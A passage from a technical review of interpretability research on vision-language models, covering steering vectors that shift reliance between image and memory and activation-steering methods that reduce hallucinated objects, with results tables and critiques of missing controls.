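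The vector may work by making later attention heads copy more from the image. On the colour task, the researchers found that changing "most" to "this" in the prompt raised LLaVA-Next's attention to the image positions by 13%, and that adding the vector raised it much further. Because the vector has a stronger effect than the wording change it was derived from, the steered model may be in a state that ordinary prompts do not produce.

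### A learned direction in text-only models

Researchers can compute a direction by averaging, or learn one by adjusting a vector until it switches answers as reliably as possible. The method used for images comes from *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024), which studied text-only models.

A language model received a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", and a question asking for the capital of France. An instruction told the model either to follow the statement or to ignore it. An example counted as correct only if the model answered "London" when told to follow the statement and "Paris" when told to ignore it. Pair accuracy is the share of examples that are correct in this sense, so a model that always follows the statement scores zero.

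Their main model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 fine-tuned on this task. They copied the outputs of its attention layers at the last position from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. Copying the outputs from layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. But the answer from the statement became likely only after layer 24, which suggests that the earlier layers carry a choice of source and later layers fetch the answer. A direction for source selection requires the choice to be separate from the answer in this way.

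The researchers learned a direction at layer 16, removed the instruction from the prompt, and set the activation's value along the direction to 6 to steer the model toward the statement or −6 to steer it toward memory. Pair accuracy was 83%, compared with 95% with instructions. The same direction gave 73% in the ordinary chat version of the model, which was not fine-tuned on the task, far better than that version did with instructions. In the base model, which is not trained to follow instructions, the direction scored 0% on its own but worked very well once the prompt included ten worked examples.

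Minder and colleagues also checked whether models set this value on their own. In differently trained versions of the model, they measured the gap between the average values under the two instructions. Versions with larger gaps did better at the task, with a correlation of 0.908. This is better evidence than steering alone that the model uses the direction, because the model produced these values without intervention.

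They report that both fine-tuning and steering worked better when the model could copy the answer straight from the statement than when it had to infer it. This limit matters for images because a model cannot copy the word "blue" from a picture and has to recognise the colour before finding the word.

### The same method with images

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, carried this method over to six VLMs, two each from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. Their benchmark, WhatIfVis, has 3,049 pictures that contradict common knowledge, in five groups:

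- Spatial-Temporal, such as the Eiffel Tower surrounded by desert
- Color, such as a watermelon with a red rind
- Count, such as an animal with the wrong number of legs
- Size, where the usual order of two objects is reversed
- Weight, such as a balance scale on which a pencil outweighs a basketball

The instruction is either to consider only the image or to ignore it. As in the text experiments, a model has to get both versions right. For most results, the researchers compared the probabilities of two answers, one from the image and one from memory, and took the more probable one as the model's answer. Guessing at random on each version would score 25%.

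Before looking for a direction, they checked that the visual evidence survives inside the model. They trained a decoder on ordinary photographs to redraw a picture from the final-layer activations at the image positions. Then they gave it activations from pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. Annotators found that 93–98% of the redrawn animals also had the wrong number of legs, even though the three models tested had answered almost none of the questions about these pictures correctly. Because the decoder had trained only on ordinary photographs, the leg count must have come from the activations. But the decoder is a large trained network, so it may recover information stored in a form that the language model can't use.

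To find the direction, the researchers first fine-tuned each model to follow the two instructions, because the original models got both versions right too rarely to study. The 1,136 training examples came only from Spatial-Temporal. The researchers then copied attention outputs between runs, as Minder and colleagues had done, and located a band of layers in each fine-tuned model that controls whether it answers from the image or from memory. The bands were in the middle to upper part of the network, at depths that varied by model, and the widest covered 12 layers.

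At the last position after such a band, they learned a unit vector u. Take two runs with the same picture and question but opposite instructions, and call their activations h₁ and h₂. The method replaces the first run's value along u with the second run's value:

h₁ becomes h₁ − (h₁·u)u + (h₂·u)u

Training adjusts only u until the first run gives the second run's answer. The part of h₁ orthogonal to u stays the same, so any change in the answer must come from changing one number, the component of h₁ along u.

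At test time there is no second run and no instruction. The researchers load the original model, without the fine-tuning, and clamp its value along u to a constant c. They use one constant for the image and another for memory, chosen for each model on Spatial-Temporal examples:

h becomes h − (h·u)u + cu

In the earlier example, where h = (3, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), removing h's component along the direction leaves (1.44, −1.08). Clamping to 6 then adds (3.6, 4.8) and gives (5.04, 3.72), whose projection is exactly 6. Clamping erases the original values along the direction by setting every example to the same one, whereas ordinary steering shifts every example by the same amount and so preserves the differences between them.

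Average pair accuracy over the six models was as follows:

| Condition | Pair accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model with instructions | 14.7 |
| Original model, no instructions, random vector | 5.9 |
| Original model, no instructions, learned vector | 37.7 |
| Fine-tuned model with instructions | 52.7 |

The learned vector raised the scores of all six models by 14.4 to 34.8 points. The researchers retrained it from different random starts in five models, and the scores barely changed. When the model had to write out the exact answer instead of ranking two candidates, it succeeded 8.2% of the time with instructions, 17.9% with the vector and 35.9% after fine-tuning.

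The random vector's score of 5.9% is best compared with zero, not with the 14.7% baseline. Without an instruction, the two versions of each question are identical, so a vector with no effect would produce the same answer twice and score zero. The random vector therefore had a small effect. The paper instead compares 5.9% with the baseline and takes the lower score as a sign that an untuned direction disrupts the model. The learned vector's 37.7% is also best compared with 5.9% or zero, which makes the result stronger than the paper's headline gain of 23 points.

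### What the vector leaves unchanged

The published accuracies for each instruction allow a finer breakdown. If a model prefers the image answer in 54.7% of examples when steered towards the image, and gets both versions right in 37.7%, then in 17.0% (the difference) it prefers the image answer whichever way it is steered. The other shares follow by similar subtraction.

| Condition | Switches correctly | Always image answer | Always memory answer | Switches the wrong way |
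|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, instructions | 14.7 | 31.0 | 54.2 | 0.1 |
| Original, learned vector | 37.7 | 17.0 | 39.9 | 5.4 |
| Fine-tuned, instructions | 52.7 | 9.8 | 35.7 | 1.8 |

Instructions alone did not change the original models' preferred answer in about 85% of cases. The vector improved control by reducing this to 57%, which is still more than half. In most of these failures, the models preferred the answer from memory both times.

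Accuracy at following the image, the measure most relevant to faithfulness, was 54.7% with the vector, 9.0 points higher than the 45.7% achieved with an instruction to consider only the image. Accuracy at ignoring the image rose by nearly as much, from 68.9% to 77.6%, and remained far higher. Fine-tuning left a similar gap, with 62.5% accuracy at following the image and 88.4% at ignoring it.

This looks like the reverse of what Golovanevsky and colleagues found, since their models switched towards the image more easily than towards memory. The choice of tasks probably explains part of the difference. They tested only colour and size, and the original models in *Seeing or Knowing?* also leaned towards the image on those two tasks, though these models leaned towards memory on Spatial-Temporal, Count and Weight. There may be no direction in which models are generally easier to steer.

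The tasks also differed greatly in how well any kind of control worked. Without steering, pair accuracy was 32.8% on Color and 20.8% on Spatial-Temporal, but 2.8% on Count and 0.5% on Weight. Fine-tuning on Spatial-Temporal brought that task and Color close to 80%. Count improved but stayed low, and Weight barely moved. The gains from steering followed the same order, so the average of 37.7% should not be read as the vector's effect on a typical task. (Weight is also a small test, with only 67 pictures.)

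Li and colleagues suggest that Weight is hard to control because the answer requires a further inference. The model has to identify which side of the scale is lower and then infer that the pencil is heavier, despite a strong expectation otherwise. Increasing the model's reliance on the image does not supply that inference.

A comparison with text supports this explanation. Each picture in WhatIfVis comes with a sentence that states the same odd fact. When the original models were given the sentence instead of the picture, their pair accuracy rose from 2.8% to 60.4% on Count and from 0.5% to 29.2% on Weight. They were about equally good at ignoring either source (69.5% for text and 68.9% for images), but they followed the text 73.9% of the time and the image only 45.7%. As the paper acknowledges, the sentence makes the task easier because it states the answer outright. Still, the text results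 show that the models do not have a general inability to overrule their memory.

The paper concludes that tasks differ in the model's access to the visual evidence rather than in its later decision between sources. This seems to conflict with the paper's broader claim that the models encode the evidence but fail to control their reliance on it. Both can be true if the picture's content is present at the image positions but the model does not turn it into a count or comparison that the last position can use. In that case, a direction for source selection can help only when the model has derived a usable answer from the image, and on some tasks it mostly has not.

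### Whether the model uses this direction itself

Steering an unmodified model with a learned vector shows that the later layers respond to changes along that vector. It doesn't show that the model makes such changes on its own, or that its everyday mistakes come from a wrong value along the vector. Li and colleagues' method makes both even harder to infer, because they located the layers in fine-tuned models, trained u there explicitly to switch answers, and only then applied it to the original models. They say the original models were not necessarily steerable already, and claim only that the trade-off between image and memory is "reachable" through a vector.

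The vector fitted to the fine-tuned model also works in the original model, on tasks not used to learn it, so the original layers must already respond to that direction in a useful way. If fine-tuning had built an entirely new mechanism, a vector fitted to that mechanism should have little effect in the original model.

*Seeing or Knowing?* does not report a visual counterpart of the 0.908 correlation. One could record the original model's value along u, without clamping, on pictures such as the blue banana, and compare the cases where it answers "blue" with those where it answers "yellow". If the values differ, the direction could explain the error. If they are the same, clamping the direction can still change the answer, but the model does not use it to choose between "blue" and "yellow", and the errors arise somewhere else.

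Training taught the models to respond to "consider only the image" and "ignore the image", so u may represent which instruction the model received. In the blue banana case, nobody told the model to ignore the image, so it may already be set to use the image and fail anyway. The vector outperformed the written instruction, 54.7% to 45.7%, which suggests that it does somewhat more than replace the instruction, but the 9-point difference leaves little for a separate mechanism to explain.

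### When the rival is a passage of text

An image can also conflict with text from the user, such as a caption that describes the wrong scene. If models had one general setting for how much they rely on the image, it should also affect how they resolve these conflicts.

In *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built MC², a benchmark of 2,000 such conflicts covering eight kinds of question. The models they tested answered over 95% of the questions correctly when given only the image or only the text, so failure to understand either source should explain few of the errors. When given both sources and no instruction, most models favoured the text. Of the answers that matched either source, 13.4% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's and 78.6% of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's matched the image.

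Their vector is the average difference between last-position activations when the prompt says to answer from the text and when it says to answer from the image. They scaled it to about the length of a typical activation and added or subtracted it at every position in one layer. In Qwen2-VL-7B, steering toward the image raised the share of answers that matched the image from 15.3% to 48.1%, compared with 32.3% for an instruction alone. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, steering toward the text raised the share that matched the text from 35.4% to 63.6%. Four worked examples in the prompt did almost as well, at 61.1%.

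The most useful evidence on whether a single direction is enough comes from eight vectors, each built on one kind of question and tested on the whole benchmark. In Qwen2.5-VL, their scores ranged from 47.4% for the vector built on counting questions to 70.0% for the one built on questions about feelings. All eight scored above the unsteered 35.4%, and four exceeded or came close to the 63.6% of a vector built on all the kinds of question together. In LLaVA-OneVision, the eight vectors scored between 53.4% and 59.3%. So within this benchmark the different kinds of question share much of one direction, though counting is again the weak case.

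The steering has to be the right strength. At twice the standard strength, LLaVA-OneVision's score fell from 57.1% to 3.9% because the model stopped producing sensible language, while Qwen2.5-VL kept improving up to 1.5 times the standard strength and then deteriorated. The method failed altogether on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which follows instructions too poorly for the two prompts to produce a meaningful difference.

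Zhang and colleagues also tried the vector on questions about pictures accompanied by misleading text. Qwen2-VL's accuracy rose from 6.0% to only 18.4%. The vector did not help on questions about attributes, although an instruction did. The researchers suspect that one global vector misses details that matter for individual examples.

### What a fixed push misses

*Beyond Modality Preference* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) supports that suspicion. The study blurred the pictures in MC² step by step. Given only the image, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 85.4% of the time with a sharp picture and 77.4% of the time with a moderately blurred one. When conflicting text was present, the same blur cut the share of answers that followed the image from 47.3% to 14.1%, even though the model could usually still read the blurred picture. Reliance on the image therefore depends on how clear each picture is, and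 a push of constant size does not adjust for this.

Pan and colleagues steered the model through its attention heads rather than with a vector. They ran the model on the image alone, on the text alone and on both, then copied each head's output from the single-source runs into the combined run. Ten examples were enough to identify the 30 heads, among more than a thousand, that most consistently moved the answer towards the copied source. They then steered the model by raising those heads' attention scores for one source and lowering them for the other.

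The table shows results on MC² when the model is meant to follow the image, with Zhang and colleagues' vector for comparison. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that matched the image, then the percentage that matched the text.

| Model | No steering | Instruction | Vector | Attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.3 / 42.2 | 61.1 / 28.5 | 60.0 / 27.6 | 79.5 / 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.7 / 55.3 | 48.8 / 39.5 | 51.8 / 10.6 | 59.8 / 16.0 |
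| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 33.5 / 54.6 | 38.8 / 49.8 | 43.7 / 25.4 | 61.0 / 25.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 30.1 / 56.8 | 41.9 / 45.6 | 29.9 / 15.0 | 51.7 / 24.3 |

In the InternVL3 row, the vector reduced the share of answers based on the text from 56.8% to 15.0%, but answers based on the image did not increase, so over half of the answers matched neither source. Steering a model away from one source does not necessarily move it towards the other. If only text answers were counted, a vector that merely damages the model's use of the text would look successful.

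The comparison is not entirely even, because Pan and colleagues used the vector at a quarter of its standard strength in Qwen3-VL to keep the model's answers stable. A better-tuned vector might have done more. Their own intervention also comes close to hiding the unwanted source. It adds up to 30 to the attention scores for the chosen source and subtracts up to 30 from those for the other, before the softmax exponentiates the scores to produce weights. For the most influential head, this multiplies the relative weight of the chosen source by about e⁶⁰, so the head gives the other source almost no weight. Deleting the text gave Qwen3-VL a score of 85.4% on these questions, higher than any steering did. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that using one source alone is a strong baseline when someone has already decided which to trust.

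An adaptive version varies the steering strength for each example. It runs the model on each source separately, compares the two sets of predictions, and steers more strongly when they differ. At the chosen threshold, it distinguished conflicting from matching pairs with a balanced accuracy of 78.5%. This avoids needless steering when the sources match, but requires two extra model runs.

The results from intervening on attention heads are compatible with a single direction. Golovanevsky et al. and Zhang et al. both found that their vectors shifted attention between sources in later layers, so a direction could be the signal that the heads act on. But if a few dozen heads each respond to several signals, such as the clarity of the picture and the wording of the question, one vector would control only some of what determines whether the model relies on the image or on what it already knows.

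### Choosing the image and being faithful to it

A direction that selects a source captures only whether the model answers from the image or from what it already knows, but a faithful answer must also match the image. In the blue strawberry experiments, answers drawn from the image are also faithful to it, because the pictures are clear and each has one obvious answer. When the model can misread a picture, it may draw on the image and still give an unfaithful answer.

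*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes vectors for individual colours, built from images of simple coloured shapes. Subtracting the vector for red and adding the one for blue made a Qwen model describe a red rose as blue. On 60 real photographs, the most reliable version of the method produced the intended wrong colour at least 84.7% of the time in each of three models. The intervention changes what the model perceives without directing it to prefer its memory, which would have favoured red. The model may well be relying on its visual evidence as usual, but that evidence is now false. A monitor that checked only whether the model was set to use the image could therefore pass the answer as faithful.

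The opposite mismatch occurs when a model set to answer from memory calls an ordinary banana yellow. Conflict experiments deliberately leave out such cases, because the answer would be the same whether it came from the image or from memory. But these cases make up most of ordinary use, and a direction learned only from conflicts may behave differently when the image and memory agree.

The image is also not always the right source. Someone who asks what colour most strawberries are wants the answer from memory, whatever the picture shows. Steering along the direction can move the model towards one source, but a separate procedure has to choose which. Zhang and colleagues tested this by degrading either the image or the text in each example and asking the model for the answer supported by the intact source. To estimate which source was reliable, they ran the model with each one removed in turn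 and measured how far the probability of its answer fell. This picked the right source 85.3% of the time. Steering towards the chosen source raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 49.1% to 58.2%, compared with 62.7% when the researchers supplied the correct choice.

Mirages would be a better test of what the direction represents. A researcher could remove the image, ask a question that requires it, and steer the model towards the image. If the direction makes answers depend on visual evidence, the model should say more often that it has no image. If the direction only makes the model answer as if it were describing an image, the model should invent more details and state them more confidently.

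## Steering to reduce hallucinated objects and details

Most hallucinations happen with ordinary photographs. For example, a model may describe a woman on a couch and add a remote control that is not there. Unlike the blue strawberry example, these errors do not come with two rival answers to contrast, so researchers look for a more general "hallucination vector", which should point from invented content towards faithful content whatever the picture shows. Adding such a vector reduces invented objects, in one case by almost half. It is much less clear that these vectors capture faithfulness, or that one of them is enough.

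### Building and applying the vector

In *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) computed a steering direction from 50 images, each with an accurate caption and a version that a GPT model had altered to include hallucinations. They ran the VLM on each image with each of its captions and took the difference between the two sets of activations at the last token. They kept only the main axis of variation across the 50 differences, to remove whatever was specific to one image.

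Steering vectors can also come from comparing clean images with degraded ones. Liu and colleagues found that adding noise to an image barely changes most of the image encoder's features but changes about 15% of them a lot. Averaging the features over many noisy copies reduced hallucinations, although noise by itself increased them. They therefore averaged the encoder's activations over 50 randomly masked copies of an image and subtracted the activations for the original. The resulting vectors are meant to stabilize the features without the extra encoder runs. Their method, Visual and Textual Intervention (VTI), combines these visual vectors with textual ones.

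The method then adds the same multiple of the vector v to the activation of every new token that the language model generates. This includes words like "the" and "and", because the method doesn't distinguish words that name objects from other words.

Later studies built vectors from the model's own mistakes. Su, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering Decoding*, had each model describe 1,000 photographs from MSCOCO, a standard collection with labels for 80 kinds of object. They marked every token in a sentence as hallucinated if the sentence named an absent object, and subtracted the average hallucinated activation from the average clean one. Their method runs the model twice at each step, once with the vector added and once with it subtracted, and combines the two scores for each word:

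score = (1 + α) · score with v added − α · score with v subtracted

Suppose that adding v gives "couch" a score of 3 and "table" a score of 2, while subtracting v gives them scores of 3 and 4. With α = 1, combining the two sets of scores leaves "couch" at 3 but lowers "table" to 0, because the combination penalises words that score higher when the model is steered towards hallucination.

In *SHARP*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) built separate vectors for two causes of hallucination: relying on learned language patterns and accepting a false assumption in the question. They used questions designed to trigger each cause, had GPT-4o-mini judge the model's answers, and compared the activations just before right and wrong answers. They then inserted a weighted mix of the two vectors at layer 10.

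Shi, Yang and Liu (2026), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, trained a steering vector instead of computing it by averaging. They used a single image for which the model had produced both a good and a bad caption. Training makes the good caption more likely and the bad one less likely, while keeping the vector near an "anchor" computed by comparing the features of the real picture with those of a picture that another model draws from the VLM's caption. They add the finished vector to the image positions at one layer, not to the generated words.

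### Results with fixed vectors

All four studies used CHAIR to measure the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mention an object not in the picture. The table gives each figure before and after steering. "Real objects named" is recall, the share of objects in the picture that the caption mentions.

| Study | Captions with an invented object (%) | Real objects named (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
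| Liu and colleagues | 51.0 → 35.8 | 75.2 → 76.8 | 102.2 → 93.8 |
| Su and colleagues | 51.0 → 40.0 | 82.8 → 82.0 | not given |
| Wu and colleagues | 52.8 → 34.8 | 77.3 → 59.7 | 93.4 → 93.4 |
| Shi and colleagues | 53.0 → 28.8 | 81.0 → 77.3 | not given |

The effects on other models were often smaller. VTI took InstructBLIP from 54.0% to 43.4%, and SHARP took LLaVA-Next from 35.8% to 31.8%.

On POPE's yes-or-no questions, the gains depend heavily on the baseline. Su and colleagues found that unsteered LLaVA-1.5 scored 81.5% on the MSCOCO questions when it sampled answers according to their probabilities, and 85.1% when it always chose the most likely word. VTI and the one-shot vector reached 86.5% and 86.3%, but from a baseline of 79.8% in their own studies. If the set-ups are otherwise comparable, their gains of more than 6 points shrink to between 1 and 2 points against the 85.1% baseline.

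### How many directions these methods use

VTI uses a different vector at every layer of the language model and thousands more in the image encoder, one for each layer and position. The encoder vectors alone lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR score to 43.2%, the language-model vectors alone to 41.0%, and both together to 35.8%. The two sets therefore seem to correct partly different errors. Some invented objects may come from the encoder and others from learned word patterns, in which case no direction in the language model alone would correct both.

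Activation Steering Decoding uses 32 vectors in LLaVA-1.5, one per layer, and much of its effect comes from contrasting two runs of the model. When Su and colleagues only added the vectors, POPE accuracy rose by at most 1.8 points on MSCOCO and by less on two other question sets, A-OKVQA and GQA. At the highest steering strength, accuracy fell below that of the unsteered model by about 3 points on A-OKVQA and about 3.5 on GQA. The full method raised accuracy by 2.9 points on MSCOCO, 6.1 on A-OKVQA and 6.9 on GQA.

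SHARP combines two vectors with weights fixed in advance, so in effect it adds a single vector at one layer. On POPE's hardest questions, either vector alone improved Qwen-VL, and the best mix gave about 40% of the weight to the vector for learned patterns. But the whole gain in Wu and colleagues' main results was only 1.8 points (82.1% to 83.9%), so it is hard to tell which mix is better. Their probes could also distinguish between hallucinations with different causes, but the examples for each cause came from a different set of questions, so a probe could succeed just by recognising a question with a false premise.

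The one-shot vector is the strongest evidence for a single dimension, because steering with just 4,096 numbers at one layer nearly halved the rate of captions with invented objects. But as with the learned vector in *Seeing or Knowing?*, the model may not use that direction without steering.

When Shi and colleagues trained vectors on ten randomly chosen examples, the vectors cut the share of captions containing hallucinations to 24.6% on average, slightly below the 25.8% for their carefully selected example. But the share of real objects named fell to 67.4%, compared with 77.6% for the selected example. So it is easy to find a vector that lowers the hallucination score, but harder to find one that also preserves the rest of the description. The effect also depended on the layer, with strong steering reducing hallucinations at layers 1 to 5 and increasing them at layers 10 to 22.

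### Saying "no" more often

Steering may have raised some POPE scores just by making the model say "no" more often. None of the four studies gives the share of "yes" answers in its main results, but it can be worked out, because half of the correct answers are "yes". Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and recall here is the share of present objects that get a "yes". Then:

share of "yes" answers = recall / (2 × precision)

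A bias towards "no" explains little of VTI's improvement. On the hardest questions, VTI raised LLaVA-1.5's precision from 76.1% to 84.3% and its recall from 76.8% to 80.0%, whereas a bias towards "no" would have lowered recall. The share of "yes" answers barely moved, from 50% to 47%. SHARP made LLaVA-Next answer "yes" more often on the same kind of question (from 43% to 50%), and nearly all of the improvement came from recognising more objects that were there.

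Activation Steering Decoding looks worse on this test. Su and colleagues report only accuracy and F1, which combines precision and recall, but these two scores give a fair estimate of the rates below. On GQA, LLaVA-1.5's share of "yes" answers fell from roughly 70% to just over half. It wrongly accepted far fewer absent objects (about 20%, down from about 45%), but it also recognised fewer of the present objects (about 86%, down from nearly all). Qwen-VL-Chat's share of "yes" answers rose from 27% to 41%. It recognised many more present objects but also wrongly accepted more absent ones.

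Both models ended up closer to an even split between "yes" and "no", which by itself raises accuracy on a balanced test. Signal detection theory provides a standard way to measure how well a model distinguishes present objects from absent ones, separately from how readily it says "yes". By this measure, neither model improved on GQA, even though both gained more accuracy there (6.9 and 8.5 points) than on the other two question sets when they always chose the most likely word. LLaVA-1.5 did improve somewhat on MSCOCO, the dataset used to derive the vectors. The vectors may therefore carry some information about MSCOCO's objects, while elsewhere they mainly corrected each model's bias towards one answer.

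### Shorter captions and fewer objects

Su and colleagues also found that hallucination rates rise as captions get longer, sharply at around 80 tokens. Shorter captions therefore lower a model's CHAIR score, and so does naming fewer objects in a caption of the same length.

On the CHAIR benchmark, LLaVA-1.5's captions kept their average length of 93.4 with SHARP, but the share of real objects they named fell by nearly 18 points. Wu and colleagues write that their method reduces hallucinations without this kind of loss, which is true of LLaVA-Next but not of LLaVA-1.5 on CHAIR. On the AMBER benchmark, LLaVA-1.5 named slightly more of the real objects with SHARP (52.1%, up from 50.3%), while the share of its descriptions containing hallucinations fell from 51.0% to 39.2%. Naming fewer real objects therefore probably doesn't fully explain the drop in hallucinations.

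The same study reran VTI and found invented objects in 36.8% of captions, nearly the same as Liu and colleagues had reported. But the captions averaged 66.7 in length and named 66.6% of the real objects, about 10 percentage points fewer than in Liu and colleagues' results. Liu and colleagues had chosen steering strengths for this test that kept captions at a similar length, and used much higher strengths on other tests. A difference in strength could explain the discrepancy, which also means that a CHAIR score is of little use without recall and caption length.

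Length can also affect the vector itself. Invented objects tend to come late in a caption, so the hallucinated tokens that Su and colleagues averaged must come from later positions than the clean ones. Part of their vector probably points from late positions to early ones. Adding it might make the model write as if it had just started the caption and were still naming the obvious things. Liu and colleagues' paired captions are less prone to this problem because both activations come from the end of a caption about the same image.

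The same confound affects Su and colleagues' probe, which identified hallucinated tokens with 82.5% accuracy in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5. All the tokens in a sentence also share a label. Unless the train-test split kept each image's tokens together, some test tokens came from sentences used to train the probe.

### Different questions, different vectors

Several later studies argue that one vector cannot cover all hallucinations. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how the output of each attention head in LLaVA-1.5 changed between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, and between a clean and a noisy picture. Across 3,000 examples, the heads that changed most were mainly in layer 30 for right and wrong answers, and in layer 31 for clean and noisy pictures. The paper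 concludes that truthfulness and visual perception mostly use different heads.

Both layers are at the very end of the network, where activations are close to the final word scores, so some of the difference in activations between right and wrong answers may just reflect their different words. Ranking heads by the raw size of the change also favours heads with generally large outputs.

Yin and colleagues then sorted the questions into four groups by meaning and compared the truthfulness differences for each group. The groups formed separate clumps on a two-dimensional t-SNE map. The t-SNE technique keeps neighbouring points together but does not preserve angles, so vectors in separate clumps could still point in nearly the same direction. The cosine similarities between the groups' vectors would be better evidence of whether their directions differ.

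The behavioural tests are more convincing. The method stores one truthfulness vector for each group, picks the group closest to the user's question, and adds that group's vector at selected attention heads, along with a separate vector for visual perception. On MME, a benchmark of paired yes-or-no questions, the method did better on every subtest than a version that combined the truthfulness vectors into one. With the combined vector, Qwen-VL scored lower on questions about position than it did without steering.

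Yin and colleagues also rebuilt the vectors using only questions about whether an object is present. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's scores on MME, whose subtests are each scored out of 200.

| Vectors | Existence | Count | Position | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190.0 | 153.3 | 113.3 | 148.3 |
| From existence questions only | 195.0 | 158.3 | 123.3 | 153.3 |
| From varied questions | 195.0 | 158.3 | 133.3 | 173.3 |

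Vectors from existence questions gave the full gain on existence and counting, half of it on position and a fifth of it on colour. This is some of the best evidence that a direction found for objects misses other details. But each subtest has only 30 images, and one answer can move the score by up to 5 points, so the 20-point difference on colour could come from as few as four answers.

The captioning result supports the opposite conclusion. The method chooses its vectors based on the wording of the request, and CHAIR normally uses the same request for every image, so the method must have applied the same vectors to every image. These vectors, spread over many attention heads, cut LLaVA-1.5's share of captions containing hallucinations from 51.0% to 30.8%. The reduction was much smaller in newer models, from 47.4% to 43.2% in Qwen2.5-VL and from 28.4% to 26.4% in InternVL3.

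### Removing many directions at once

*Beyond Global Editing* (Cheraghian, Dastmalchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that errors about objects, attributes and relations each have their own directions, which only partly overlap. The researchers compute the difference in activations between faithful and altered captions for many images, sort the differences into clusters, and extract a few main directions from each cluster. For a new image, they mask 70% of the picture and use the resulting change in activations to decide how much weight each cluster gets. They then remove the weighted mix of directions from the activations.

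With the settings they chose for captions, this comes to 28 directions in LLaVA-1.5, 88 in MiniGPT-4 and 160 in mPLUG-Owl2. The benefit over treating every image the same way was small. In LLaVA-1.5, an earlier method that removes one shared set of directions reduced the share of hallucinating captions from 20.4% to 15.2%, and the adaptive version reduced it to 14.6%. This 0.6-point difference is no larger than the variation between repeated runs of the earlier method. Cheraghian and colleagues do not report how much the clusters' directions overlap, so these modest gains are the main evidence for their claim about separate kinds of error.

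Their most useful experiment varied the number of directions per cluster in LLaVA-1.5:

| Directions per cluster | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with an invented object (%) | 16.2 | 14.6 | 13.2 | 11.3 |
| BLEU | 15.6 | 15.6 | 13.4 | 12.7 |

BLEU measures how closely the wording matches reference captions. One direction per cluster gave most of the improvement, and going from one to four helped a little more without lowering BLEU. Beyond four, the hallucination score kept improving but the captions got worse. The extra directions were probably removing ordinary content, so the first row alone is not good evidence that hallucination takes up at least 64 dimensions per cluster.

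Sparse autoencoders offer another way to steer with many directions, because a researcher can adjust any selection of the features they find. It is not yet clear that this helps. In the recoloured-object experiments by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, adjusting 100 such features did about as well as adding a single mean difference.

### A new direction for every token

Other methods compute a new direction for each word. In *ROT*, Du, Zhan and Yang (2026) used 3,000 CHAIR examples with LLaVA-1.5 to compare each token's activation with two attention-weighted averages, one over the preceding text and one over the image positions. Activations for invented objects were less similar to both averages than those for real objects. In one caption, an invented clock had similarities of 0.36 to the text and 0.20 to the image, compared with 0.54 and 0.36 for a real fence in the steered caption. If models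 hallucinated because they relied too much on text, activations for invented objects should have been unusually similar to the text average.

This counts against a single axis with the image at one end and language habits at the other. It does not rule out another kind of shared direction, since activations that leave different contexts could all drift the same way. The late position of invented objects may confound this result too, because the text average covers more words by then.

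When an activation in the middle layers is too far from both averages, ROT rotates it towards a mix of the two without changing its length. In the layers after that, it blends each activation with the one from the previous layer. The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object fell from 54.4% to 33.0%. The usual side effects, fewer real objects and shorter captions, don't explain the drop, because the captions included as many real objects as before (75.6%, compared with 75.2%) and were slightly longer.

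Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Models Where to Deviate*, studied attention instead, comparing where in the picture a model attends while writing each word with where it attended while reading the request. Across 500 MSCOCO images, the hallucination rate rose as captions got longer, and so did this discrepancy in the first three layers. But the discrepancy had no significant effect on the accuracy of the model's final predictions, and the researchers do not consider it the main cause of hallucination.

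In the middle layers, the discrepancy differed between real and invented objects, but the difference had the opposite sign in Qwen2.5-VL to that in the other three models. Hu and colleagues therefore use 100 examples to set the sign for each model. Their method then builds a new vector for each token and layer from the image features the model is attending to. The discrepancy concerns patterns of attention, not directions in activation space, but its change of sign suggests that a correction tuned on one model could make another worse.

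### Controls that are missing

Some studies report more about side effects than others. This table gives the main results of the seven studies whose benchmark scores appear above.

| Study | Real objects named in captions | Caption length | Precision and recall on POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | yes | yes | yes |
| Su and colleagues | yes | only hallucination rate by length | no |
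| Wu and colleagues | yes | yes | yes |
| Shi and colleagues | yes | no | no |
| Yin and colleagues | no | no | yes |
| Cheraghian and colleagues | no | no | precision only |
| Du and colleagues | yes | yes | no |

In their main results, the seven papers neither report the share of "yes" answers nor compare their vectors with random ones of the same length. Li and colleagues included a random vector in *Seeing or Knowing?*, which made their result much easier to interpret.

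An experiment by Du and colleagues suggests why this control matters. They switched off the rotation and kept only the blending of neighbouring layers, which uses no hallucination direction. The share of captions with an invented object still fell from 54.5% to 40.5%, almost the same result as Activation Steering Decoding achieved with its 32 vectors. Damping the last layers may simply make a model more conservative in naming objects, and steering in a random direction might do the same.

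## Ablation and patching experiments

To test whether a model's own mistakes depend on a direction, researchers remove the direction and check whether the mistakes stop. Steering the model along the direction does not show this dependence.

Steering tests whether adding a direction to a model's activations is sufficient to produce a behaviour. Ablation tests whether the direction is necessary, by removing it and checking whether the behaviour stops. Steering can succeed with a change far larger than any the model produces on its own, whereas ablation only removes what is already there. If a model stops hallucinating objects when a direction is removed, its own activations along that direction were probably contributing to the hallucinations.

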